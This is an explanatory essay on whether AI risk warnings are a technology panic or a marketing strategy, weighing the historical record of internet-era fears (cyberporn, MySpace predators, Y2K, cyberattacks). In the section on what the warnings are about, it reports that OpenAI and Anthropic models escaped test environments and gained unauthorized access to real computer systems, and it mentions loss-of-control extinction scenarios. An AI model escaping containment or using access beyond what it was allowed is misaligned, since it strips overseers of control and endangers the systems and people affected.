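# Are warnings about AI another technology panic, or a way to raise the value of AI companies?

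## The two arguments against AI warnings, and the terms they use

Since 2023, the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies and many scientists in the field have warned that AI could do severe harm, including causing human extinction. A dispute over how to interpret these warnings intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Huamani reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, were both preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. The timing prompted skepticism and jokes on social media, according to Peck in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026).

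People who dismiss the warnings mostly rely on one of two arguments. The panic argument is that people's fears about earlier technologies, above all the internet, were exaggerated, and that their fears about AI are too. The marketing argument is that AI companies talk up the danger because a frightening product looks like a powerful one, which raises what investors will pay and gives the companies a say in how governments regulate them.

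Both arguments had new advocates that September. Kitson (2026) wrote in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* that any new technology brings an "unnecessary and overblown existential panic", and recalled that newspapers of the 1940s described the first electronic computers as a monster. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) put AI at the end of a list of failed prophecies about war. The list included a British prime minister's forecast that the next war would wipe out European civilization and Hans Morgenthau's declaration in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. Richard Seymour made the marketing argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), writing that insiders who speak of extinction are really telling the world how important their work is and how much money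 it deserves.

The panic argument is about whether the fear is accurate, and the marketing argument is about why people voice it, so proving one does not prove the other. A warning can be sincere but false, and it can also be self-serving but true. Morgenthau may have meant every word of his warning, but the war did not come. A roofer who would earn money from a repair may still be right that the roof is about to leak.

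The two arguments conflict slightly, because people in a panic believe their own warnings, while people running a sales campaign need not. Critics who want to use both arguments usually avoid this conflict by not accusing anyone of lying. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the technology industry has for years cultivated a myth of its own genius, so successfully that its leaders now seem to believe it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, similarly argues that the risk can be real and the talk can still work as advertising, "intentional or not." This version of the marketing argument is much easier to defend than an accusation of fraud, but it proves less because it leaves open whether the danger exists.

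### Four questions

Much of the public argument runs these matters together. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz complained in Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* that only two opinions were getting through, that AI will probably kill everyone and that anyone who warns of this is doing marketing. Pulling them apart gives four questions:

1. Is the danger exaggerated?
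2. Do the people who issue the warnings believe them?
3. Do they gain by issuing them?
4. If they do gain, does that bear on whether the warnings are true?

Different evidence is relevant to each argument. The record of earlier fears about technology and the behavior of current AI systems both help in judging whether the warnings are exaggerated. Waiting may not settle that question, though. If someone puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 percent and humanity survives, they can point out that their forecast gave survival a 90 percent chance. Mueller expects AI alarmists to do this.

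We can judge whether people believe their warnings by what they say in private and what they give up for their views. Whether anyone gains from the warnings is a separate question, about share prices, funding and laws. An employee and an employer can have opposite interests in the same warning. Kantrowitz thinks that warnings hurt AI companies, because politicians respond with proposals for pauses, but that they can benefit the individual who speaks out, who may get podcast appearances and a book deal.

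As for the last question, people tend to skip it. They show that a speaker profits and treat the matter as closed.

### Frontier AI and extinction risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, unlike a system built for one job such as reading X-rays. The most capable model changes quickly. In March 2023 it was OpenAI's GPT-4. By September 2026 OpenAI's most capable released model was Astra, and the company told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful one on August 28, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders find warnings about frontier AI hard to check partly because the warnings are often about models that the public cannot yet use or that nobody has built.

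Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all or nearly all humans. Existential risk is broader and also covers outcomes in which people survive but humanity's future is permanently ruined, for instance under a tyranny that can never fall.

Researchers often estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)," but the estimates are hard to compare because some have deadlines and others don't. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI act as its makers intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier spoken of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI could destroy humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gives his figure without a deadline. Coxon gave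 a date but no probability. Kantrowitz regards all such figures as guesswork. That may be too harsh on forecasting in general, but these figures can only express judgment, because there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate.

### Moral panic, technopanic and threat inflation

The British sociologist Stanley Cohen set out the idea of a moral panic in a 1972 book on the alarm over two youth subcultures, the mods and the rockers. In his account, a condition, an episode or a group of people comes to count as a threat to society's values, and the mass media present it as a stereotype. Editors, bishops and politicians defend those values, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. Then the alarm fades, or it leaves lasting changes in law and policy.

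No stage in that sequence depends on whether the threat is real. A justified alarm about a contaminated water supply could pass through most of the same stages. The term is a criticism because it now usually implies that the alarm is out of proportion to the harm. Anyone who calls the fear of AI a moral panic therefore has to show how large the harm is likely to be, not only that headlines are excited and politicians are worried.

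A technopanic is a moral panic about a new technology or medium. The term comes from the media scholar Alice Marwick, who used it for two American scares, over online pornography in 1996 and over sexual predators on the social network MySpace a decade later. In *To Catch a Predator?*, Marwick (2008) acknowledged that both panics had roots in legitimate concerns and that measuring the harm was not the main aim. Marwick objected to the laws that resulted from the panics.

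In Marwick's account, technopanics focus on new media, treat young people's use of those media as a sickness, and lead to attempts to control either young people or the companies that make the products. Worry about teenagers confiding in chatbots fits this description well, but worry about extinction fits badly because it has nothing to do with how young people behave. Most critics of AI warnings need the looser usage of Adam Thierer, a policy researcher then at George Mason University and an opponent of precautionary regulation of the internet. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) extended the idea to cases where the supposed victim is privacy or security.

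Thierer also borrowed the term threat inflation from the study of foreign policy, where scholars had used it to describe the selling of the Iraq War. The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than "a disinterested analysis would justify." The term combines the panic argument and the marketing argument, since it requires both an exaggeration and somebody working to produce it. Applying it also requires a disinterested analysis for comparison. One may exist for a flood or a disease, but it is harder to find for extinction by AI, because the people who know the systems best mostly work for the companies or used to. If Kantrowitz is right that the risk cannot be quantified at all, neither critics nor believers can show whether it has been inflated.

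### Valuation, IPO and prospectus

The marketing argument is mainly about valuation, which is what investors take a company to be worth. A private company's valuation comes from a funding round, in which investors buy a stake and the price of that stake implies a price for the whole company. In 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, according to Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* (2026). Post-money means that the total includes the new cash, so the investors priced the existing business at $900 billion, and their $65 billion bought about 6.7 percent of the company.

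An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. After that, the company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, but the result depends on which shares are counted. When Anthropic's first day of trading closed in November 2026, its valuation was about $1.3 trillion based on existing shares and $1.8 trillion "fully diluted," which also counts shares people have a right to receive later, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

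Before an IPO, a company must publish a prospectus, the legal document that tells buyers what they are buying and what could go wrong. Anthropic's included a warning that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. Companies can be sued for leaving out a serious risk, so the warning is weak evidence that the executives are very worried about it, and equally weak evidence that they are advertising.

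### What the warnings are about

A safety warning is a public statement that AI could cause severe harm. These warnings cover several kinds of harm, of which extinction gets the most press coverage. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei named misuse by individuals and states, economic disruption, and loss of control over AI systems, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

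Extinction warnings usually rest on loss of control, in which a system more capable than people pursues some goal and kills them because they are in the way. Misuse warnings concern a person who uses a model to cause harm, for example by designing a chemical weapon, and the model need not be more capable than people. Warnings about job loss concern AI that works as intended and costs less than employees.

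Cyberattacks can fall into more than one of these categories, because a criminal can direct a model to break into a computer or the model can do so without being told to. Huamani reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart in the summer of 2026, that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. That harm is real, though people disagree about where it leads.

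The different kinds of warning need to be distinguished because few critics reject them all. Seymour objects to talk of extinction partly because he thinks it distracts from damage AI is already doing. Much of the dispute is among people who all think AI is dangerous but disagree about how.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two public statements from the spring of 2023 shaped the later argument. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. They warned of harms including propaganda, the automation of jobs and the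 loss of control of civilization. They also quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review before training might become important "at some point," and replied that the point had come.

The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when Kahn (2023) reported on it a week later, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 31,810. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known scientists, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. A few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) said that no executives of the major AI companies had signed, and noted reports that Musk was backing a rival to ChatGPT.

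On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. This time they included the company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Bengio and Russell signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, also signed. The organizers noted in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leader of Meta, the owner of Facebook, had signed.

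The difference between the two lists of signatories is awkward for the companies. Their chiefs signed a warning that committed them to nothing, but not a letter calling for a six-month pause in their work. The comparison is imperfect, since an executive might believe in the danger and still think such a pause useless. Many professors with no AI company to promote also signed the warning, including scholars of climate, law and nuclear weapons.

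Some people were suspicious from the start. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had already written in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position. Kantrowitz, who by 2026 would deny that the warnings were marketing, speculated in May that the campaign was linked to the executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper noted that Facebook had once asked for rules and then got a say in writing them.

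## What people feared about the internet, and what happened

People who call AI warnings another technology panic rely on the example of the internet more than any other. From the early 1990s, politicians, journalists and engineers warned that computer networks would expose children to pornography and predators, let an enemy cripple a country, and break down when the year 2000 began. Critics of AI warnings tend to remember the predictions that failed, but several others came true, and some harms grew larger than almost anyone had forecast.

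### What Marty Rimm counted

In June 1995 Marty Rimm, who had just finished a degree in electrical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Marketing Pornography on the Information Superhighway* in the Georgetown Law Journal. Most of the paper's material came from adult bulletin boards rather than the internet. These boards were private computers that customers dialed over the telephone and paid to use.

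Rimm's team collected these boards' lists of file descriptions, which had 917,410 entries in total. Sixty-eight boards supplied 450,620 entries with counts of how often customers had downloaded each file. Another six supplied about 75,000 with incomplete counts, and 27 more supplied 391,790 with no counts. A computer program with a dictionary of 3,823 words sorted the descriptions by sexual content, and the team obtained only about 10,000 images to check the descriptions against. Rimm dropped text files, animations and anything without a clear description from the 450,620 entries, and based the main findings on the remaining 292,114.

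The famous 83.5 percent figure came from Usenet, not from those entries. Usenet was a worldwide collection of discussion groups that traveled partly over the internet and consisted mostly of text. A few groups were for pictures, which readers had to decode with special software. Rimm took 32 of these groups, judged 17 of them pornographic and 15 not, and counted the posts. The pornographic groups had 4,206 image posts, or 83.5 percent of the total, according to *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, a critique from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. The percentage applies only to the groups Rimm picked, and a different selection would have produced a different percentage.

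### How the number reached the Senate

Time magazine got the study before anyone else, on condition of secrecy. In *JournoPorn*, Godwin (1995) recounted his own attempt to read it. Mike Godwin, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's staff lawyer, had seen a summary and told Time's reporter, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, that he thought the study's methods were poor. He asked to read the full text in confidence, but only the editors of Time and of the law journal could see it before publication. The journal had no peer review, and its editors were law students with no particular expertise in measuring computer networks.

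Elmer-DeWitt's cover story mentioned the 917,410 items and, in the next sentence, the 83.5 percent. Few readers could have known that the two figures described different things. According to AP's *Internet Porn Survey Debated* (1995), Elmer-DeWitt said that the draft had included a sentence distinguishing bulletin boards from Usenet and the internet, but that he removed it because it was clumsy and he had to cut 50 lines.

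On June 26, 1995, Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa told the Senate that Carnegie Mellon had surveyed 900,000 images and that 83.5 percent of all computerized photographs on the internet were pornographic (Congressional Record, 1995). He had combined two separate figures. The percentage came from a count of about 5,000 Usenet posts, and nearly all of the 900,000 images came from systems outside the internet.

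Readers could have worked out a better estimate from the magazine's own figures. Time's *ONLINE EROTICA* reported that pornographic image files made up about 3 percent of Usenet messages and that Usenet made up 11.5 percent of internet traffic, which works out to about a third of 1 percent of traffic. Rimm objected that pictures take up far more space than text, so the pornographic groups accounted for 22 percent of Usenet by volume of data, or 2.5 percent of internet traffic. Rosenberg (1995), in *Talking Back to Time*, found that objection persuasive but pointed out that 2.5 percent was still modest. Time had also left out Rimm's finding about the World Wide Web, the part of the internet easiest for a child to use. Of the 11,576 websites the team examined, nine had R-rated or X-rated images.

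Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, who taught marketing at Vanderbilt University and studied commerce on computer networks, published a point-by-point critique online. They argued that Rimm had analyzed written descriptions on selected American bulletin boards and could not generalize beyond them. Time had also repeated Rimm's claim that trading sexual images might be the largest recreational use of computer networks. Hoffman and Novak replied that Rimm had counted what people posted on Usenet, not what they traded. Godwin pointed out that a first measurement cannot show a trend, yet Rimm described the study as the first of its kind and reported a trend toward more extreme material.

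Elmer-DeWitt at first dismissed some of this criticism. Godwin recalls him saying on a conference call that Godwin was an advocate and would naturally attack a study with inconvenient facts. Godwin was campaigning against internet censorship, but he was also right about the study.

The study lost its credibility within a few weeks. *Cyberporn study*, in the Columbia University magazine 21stC, reports that Grassley removed Rimm from the witness list for a Senate hearing after news of a formal inquiry into whether Rimm and his faculty advisers had broken academic rules. Twenty years later, in *Finding Marty Rimm*, Elmer-DeWitt (2015) called his article by far the worst of his career. The study's number stayed in circulation longer. 21stC, which criticized Rimm for sloppiness, traced the number to the bulletin boards, but Thierer, who treats the episode as a model technopanic, describes it as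 a share of all online images.

### The Communications Decency Act

The Senate had already passed the Communications Decency Act by 84 votes to 16 when Time's article appeared, according to the article. That order of events supports a weaker claim than the common account that a bad statistic produced a bad law. Thierer calls the study instrumental in the debate that led to the act, and Marwick ties the act directly to alarm in the media.

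Senator James Exon of Nebraska, the bill's sponsor, swayed the Senate with a blue folder of pornography. He had asked a friend to download some of the rawest pictures available, printed them and invited colleagues to look through them at his desk. Time had described the bill as close to dead only weeks earlier. After a debate on live television, few senators wanted to cast a vote that an opponent could describe as favoring pornography. Elmer-DeWitt wrote in 2015 that Exon's folder held Rimm's findings, but his own article from 1995 does not support that. Rimm's figures came later and helped a campaign that was already winning, when Grassley and Ralph Reed of the Christian Coalition used them to press for restrictions while the House was still considering the matter. The wider public was divided. In a poll of 1,000 Americans for Time and CNN, 42 percent wanted the government to control sexual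 content on computer networks much as it did on radio and television, and 48 percent did not.

The act, which President Clinton signed in February 1996, made it a crime to knowingly put "indecent" material where people under 18 could see it. Godwin had objected that such a rule would shrink the library of the internet to a children's reading room. Civil liberties groups sued, with Hoffman as an expert witness, and on June 26, 1997, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the provisions on indecent and patently offensive material violated the First Amendment. Section 230, a part of the act that had begun as a rival to Exon's bill, survived. It protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

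The Court was ruling on freedom of speech, and a law can be unconstitutional even if the harm it is meant to prevent is real. In 1995 the harm was probably small. To see such pictures, a child had to get past an age check or learn to decode Usenet files, and a 16-year-old interviewed by Time thought the chance of finding them by accident was tiny. As late as 1998, *Declaration of Expert Witness Donna Hoffman* described the chance of coming across such material by accident as slim.

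That changed as connections became faster and children got phones. *Teens and Pornography*, a survey published by Common Sense Media in 2023, found that 73 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had watched pornography online. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. The politicians of 1995 had no evidence for their claims, which were wrong at the time but closer to right by 2015. How much harm the exposure does is still disputed.

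### Predators on MySpace

A decade later the worry shifted from what children might see online to whom they might meet. MySpace was then the most popular social network in the United States, and several state attorneys general called such sites a playground for predators. In 2006 the House of Representatives passed the Deleting Online Predators Act with 410 votes. The act would have made schools and libraries block social networks on their computers. Marwick noted that it covered almost any site on which people could communicate, including wikis and discussion forums. The bill did not pass the Senate, and Thierer found that none of the state bills from that period to keep minors off social networks became law in that form.

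In 2008 the attorneys general and the technology companies set up the Internet Safety Technical Task Force, under a research center at Harvard, to measure the danger. *MySpace = Safe Space* (Mangu-Ward, 2009) quotes its main findings. Most sexual solicitations, and most meetings that began online, did not fit the picture of an older man deceiving a young child. Social networks did not appear to have raised the overall risk of solicitation, and posting personal details did not appear dangerous in itself. The task force warned that the wrong picture was leading people to ignore the larger risks.

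Some attorneys general rejected the report, saying it relied on old research. They had a point, since social networks were only a few years old. Critics of the panic cite a statistic with the same weakness, a Justice Department estimate that strangers carried out only about 115 kidnappings of the classic kind in a year. It was published in 2002, before MySpace existed. In early 2009 MySpace told the attorneys general that it had removed about 90,000 registered sex offenders from the site. This showed that offenders used social networks, as many Americans did, but not how many of the offenders had approached a child.

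The danger has since grown and changed. In 1995 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children knew of 10 or 12 prominent cases a year in which someone lured a child online. In 2024 it received more than 546,000 reports of online enticement, nearly three times as many as the year before. The 1995 and 2024 figures measure different things, and part of the recent jump came from a new law that requires companies to report such cases. Many of the recent cases involve criminals, often abroad, who trick a teenager into sending a nude picture and then demand money. Nobody pushing for the 2006 bill had described that crime, and blocking MySpace in school libraries would not have prevented it.

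### "Digital Pearl Harbor"

Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, told Congress in 1991 that poorly protected computers left the country open to an "electronic Pearl Harbor." Officials kept using the comparison for decades. In 2012 Leon Panetta, the defense secretary, warned of a cyberattack that would destroy physical systems and kill people. Thierer collected variants such as "cyber Katrina" and "cyber 9/11," and objected that no attack on a network had come close to causing the death and destruction of the original events.

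Thierer's best example is a false report of a cyberattack on a water utility. In November 2011 a blogger, relying on an official state document, reported that Russian hackers had broken into a utility in Springfield, Illinois, and caused a pump to fail. The Washington Post picked up the story, and a congressman sponsoring a bill to regulate utilities called it a wake-up call. Federal investigators then found that a contractor for the plant had logged in while traveling in Russia, and that the pump had failed for ordinary mechanical and electrical reasons.

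In 2002 the U.S. Naval War College and the research firm Gartner ran an exercise in which specialists planned a digital Pearl Harbor. They concluded that such an attack would need about $200 million and five years of preparation, and that it would do serious damage but would not kill large numbers of people.

Thierer also wrote in 2013 that nobody can be bombed with binary code, which was too confident even then, because the Stuxnet program had already wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya program against Ukraine. It spread around the world and did more than $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. In 2025 a London hospital trust concluded that a 2024 ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to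 a patient's death.

People who warned of a digital Pearl Harbor imagined one surprise attack that would shock a country into war. Instead, attackers carried out a long series of thefts, extortions and acts of sabotage that cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. The people who gave the warnings correctly saw that the systems were weak, but they were wrong about how attackers would use that weakness.

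### The year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. A program written that way would read 00 as 1900, and could then treat a loan as a century overdue or a newborn as 100 years old. The fault had already caused errors by 1992, when a 104-year-old woman in Minnesota received an invitation to join a kindergarten class.

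Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, brought the Y2K problem to wide attention with a 1993 Computerworld article, "Doomsday 2000." By 1998 the economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70 percent, and some survivalists expected civilization to collapse. Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and much of the money went to consultants who had helped spread the alarm.

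Very little happened on January 1, 2000. A ground station for American spy satellites lost much of its capacity for a few days, and some Japanese nuclear plants had minor faults in their monitoring equipment. In a more serious failure that took longer to appear, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from tests for Down syndrome.

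People still argue about what the quiet night proved. In February 2000, the U.S. Senate's special committee on the problem subtitled its final report *Crisis Averted*. Most engineers who did the repairs agree. They corrected large numbers of date errors in banks, power companies and telephone networks, and they resent hearing that their work was pointless because no disaster followed.

The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K Scare*, compared countries and organizations that had prepared for the Y2K bug with those that had done little. Italy, Russia and South Korea started later than the United States or Britain and spent far less, and many small businesses and schools did almost nothing. They had few serious problems, though they should have suffered badly if the bug had threatened catastrophe. Quiggin concluded that many organizations could have waited for noncritical systems to fail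 and then repaired them, at much lower cost.

Countries that did little, such as Italy, had advantages that explain why they escaped lightly. They relied less on old custom-built software, and manufacturers had already corrected the operating systems and commercial programs they used. Countries that started late could also use tools and lists of known faults that others had paid to develop. But these advantages do not show that Britain would have met disaster without its repairs. The repairs prevented many real failures, some of which would have been expensive. Nobody has shown that they prevented a collapse, and there is no way to rerun 1999 without them to find out. The comparison with Italy suggests that some of the money was wasted.

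### Harms that did occur

One warning in Rimm's study held up well, though almost nobody noticed it. At the university he studied, the network kept a file for each user listing the discussion groups they read, and any other user could open it. Rimm pointed out that if a student read groups about abortion and adoption, a stranger could infer that she might be pregnant. He added that network administrators could collect such details about everyone and sell them.

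Companies later built some of the largest businesses in history on such records. In August 2025 a jury in San Francisco found that Meta had illegally collected what women entered into Flo, a period-tracking app. Thierer conceded in 2013 that leaks of personal data could cause serious economic harm, but he thought other privacy fears were inflated and attributed some of them to a vague sense of "creepiness." A few months later, Edward Snowden disclosed how much internet traffic the U.S. government was collecting, which made that view much harder to defend.

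Online crime grew too. In the same speech where he misreported Rimm's figures, Grassley announced a bill against organized criminals who used computers, but it attracted far less attention than pornography did. Americans reported $17.8 million in losses to the FBI's internet fraud center in 2001 and $16.6 billion in 2024, more than 900 times as much. Some of that increase came from better reporting and from ordinary commerce moving online. But many victims never report fraud, so the true losses are higher than these figures.

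The novelist Michael Crichton predicted in Wired in 1993 that the mass media would disappear within ten years. Newspapers were still doing well in 2003. Their advertising revenue in the United States then fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023), and more than 3,000 papers have closed. The internet was a direct cause. Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, used the dates on which Craigslist, a free classified-ads site, reached different cities to estimate that it saved advertisers $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. Most of that would otherwise have gone to newspapers. Readers and advertisers gained from cheaper alternatives, so the loss to publishers overstates the loss to society, but many towns no longer have anyone reporting on local government.

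Misinformation is harder to measure. In *The Spread of True and False News Online*, Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues (2018) tracked about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that users were 70 percent more likely to pass on a false story than a true one. Facebook accepted in 2018 that it had done too little to stop people from using it to incite violence in Myanmar, where the army had driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya Muslims. But in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, Ceren Budak and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence and concluded that most people see little false content, and that a small group who go looking for it see most of it. People who warned that the internet would spread false information were right, but how far that information has changed elections or public health is much less certain.

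### Social media and teenagers' mental health

Researchers still disagree about the newest of these fears, that smartphones and social media harm teenagers' mental health. Depression and anxiety among American teenagers, especially girls, rose sharply after about 2012, when most of them were getting smartphones. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2024) argued in *The Anxious Generation* that phones and social media were a major cause. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found none, small ones or mixed ones. She added that teenagers who are already troubled may use social media more.

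Newer studies that follow the same children over time also disagree. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Jason Nagata and colleagues, 2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children, aged 9 and 10 at the start. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, more symptoms of depression tended to follow a year later. More symptoms did not lead to more use, which counts against Odgers' explanation. But a University of Manchester team led by Qiqi Cheng followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and found no sign that heavier use predicted more anxiety or depression the next year. Both teams relied on children's own reports of their use, and neither could rule out other causes in the children's lives.

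Courts have reached conclusions about social media sooner than researchers have. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their products, and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. These verdicts do not settle the scientific question. The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether certain features were a substantial cause of one woman's suffering, and they could be right about her even if the average effect on teenagers is close to zero. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social networks since December 2025, without waiting for the research or the courts.

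### Clifford Stoll and the opposite mistake

In February 1995, four months before the cyberporn story, Newsweek published a column by Clifford Stoll titled "The Internet? Bah!" Stoll, an astronomer, had become famous for tracking a hacker through the networks of a Berkeley laboratory, and he had been online for two decades. He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and that no computer network would change how government works. He mocked the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, and said his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month.

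Amazon opened in July 1995. By 2024, Americans were spending about $1.2 trillion a year online, or about 16 percent of all retail sales. In 2010, Stoll called his 1995 column a howler and said he tried to remember it whenever he felt sure of something.

Most of his facts were correct. Online shopping in 1995 was clumsy, there was no trustworthy way to pay, and reading on a screen was unpleasant. He wrongly treated these as permanent features of the internet rather than problems that people had strong reasons to solve. He also complained that the network was full of unedited material and that users could not tell what to trust, which is still a fair description.

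Other experts were just as wrong. Robert Metcalfe, who helped invent the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, predicted in a column in late 1995 that the internet would collapse under its own traffic in 1996. It didn't, and in 1997 he blended a copy of the column with water and ate it in front of an audience. Paul Krugman, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

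### The record, fear by fear

The verdicts below apply to what people predicted at the time. The table separately lists harms that arrived later or in another form.

| Fear | Who raised it | What they predicted | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online pornography (1995) | Exon, Grassley, Time | Pornography dominated the internet and children could not avoid it | It was at most about 2.5 percent of traffic. Teenagers' exposure became common years later | Exaggerated |
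| Predators on MySpace (2006) | State attorneys general, members of Congress | Strangers would use social networks to find and abuse children | A 2008 task force found no apparent rise in overall risk. Online sexual extortion grew later | Exaggerated |
| "Digital Pearl Harbor" (from 1991) | Schwartau, Panetta | One sudden attack would cripple the country and kill people | Many separate attacks, some costing billions of dollars, with few known deaths | Exaggerated |
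| Year 2000 bug | De Jager, Yardeni | Widespread computer failures, perhaps a global recession | Minor failures after repairs costing hundreds of billions of dollars | Prevented or disputed |
| Collapse of the internet (1995) | Metcalfe | Traffic would overwhelm the network in 1996 | Local outages and continued growth | False |
| Loss of privacy | Rimm, privacy advocates | Network operators would collect and sell details of people's lives | Companies and governments did so on a vast scale | Right |
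| Fraud and cybercrime | Grassley, law enforcement | Criminals would move online | Losses reported to the FBI reached $16.6 billion in 2024 | Underestimated |
| Collapse of newspapers (1993) | Crichton | Mass media would be gone in ten years | U.S. newspapers lost about 80 percent of their advertising revenue between 2005 and 2022 | Right, but too early |
| Misinformation | Stoll, later many researchers | Unedited falsehoods would spread | They did, but the effect on behavior is uncertain | Right about the spread, disputed on the harm |
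| Teenagers' mental health | Haidt | Social media would cause widespread depression and anxiety | Rates rose, but studies disagree about the cause. Two juries found against Meta in 2026 | Disputed |
| *Dismissal:* the internet will not matter much (1995) | Stoll, Krugman | Little effect on shopping, news, government or the economy | Large effects on all four | False |

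## The case that fear of AI repeats earlier panics

The record of the internet does not suit anyone who wants to say that fears about technology are always wrong. The panic argument can do without that claim. In its best form it is an argument about probability, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. New technologies regularly set off waves of public fear.
2. Most of those fears turned out to be exaggerated.
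3. The fear of AI has the same causes as the earlier fears.
4. So the fear of AI is probably exaggerated too.

The argument has some force, but only because of its premise about causes. Without that premise, it is just a list of times when other people were wrong about other things. If nostalgia, headlines and lobbying make people afraid of almost any new technology, harmless or not, then their fear is poor evidence that AI is dangerous. AI may still be dangerous, but we would need other evidence to think so.

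People have repeatedly feared new technologies. Socrates complained that writing would make learners forgetful, and a critic in 1565 complained that the printing press bombarded people with information, according to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*. *The representation of adolescent social media use* recounts worries about "reading addiction" in the eighteenth century and "radio addiction" in the 1940s. Early portable cameras caused alarm about privacy, as drones did much later. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some current concerns about AI may likewise fade as people get used to it.

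It is harder to show that most of the fears were exaggerated, because people may stop worrying about something if it proves harmless, if they make it safer, or if they get used to the damage. Predictions that can be checked are better evidence. Thierer recalls that after AOL and Time Warner announced their merger in 2000, one columnist discussed it in terms of "new totalitarianisms." By January 2003 the combined company had reported losses of $99 billion, and it soon dropped AOL from its name. Thierer complains that people who make such predictions rarely have to answer for them.

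### Thierer's account of why people panic

Thierer starts with the structure of an appeal to fear, which he takes from the philosopher Douglas Walton. The speaker describes a frightening situation, asserts that a certain action will cause it, and concludes that nobody should take that action. In the case of video games, the frightening situation is a violent child, the assertion is that violent games make children violent, and the conclusion is that children should not play them. A warning about AI can take the same form: extinction would be terrible, training more and more powerful models will lead to it, so companies should stop.

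Appeals of this kind can be sound, although Thierer treats them as fallacies or as arguments built on myths. "Don't touch that wire, it's live" has the same structure and is good advice. Whether such an appeal is sound depends on the evidence that the action would cause the harm, and Thierer's questions about video games are useful here. He asks whether anyone has shown a link between the games and real violence, whether a child's upbringing could explain the violence instead, whether all children react alike, and whether something milder than a ban would work. Someone who doubts the warnings about AI can reasonably ask for that evidence and for a milder remedy.

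Thierer then explains why weak appeals to fear succeed. People judge a risk by how easily they can remember or imagine it, so they worry more about a plane crash than a fall from a ladder, which is far more common. He adds six causes that build on this habit.

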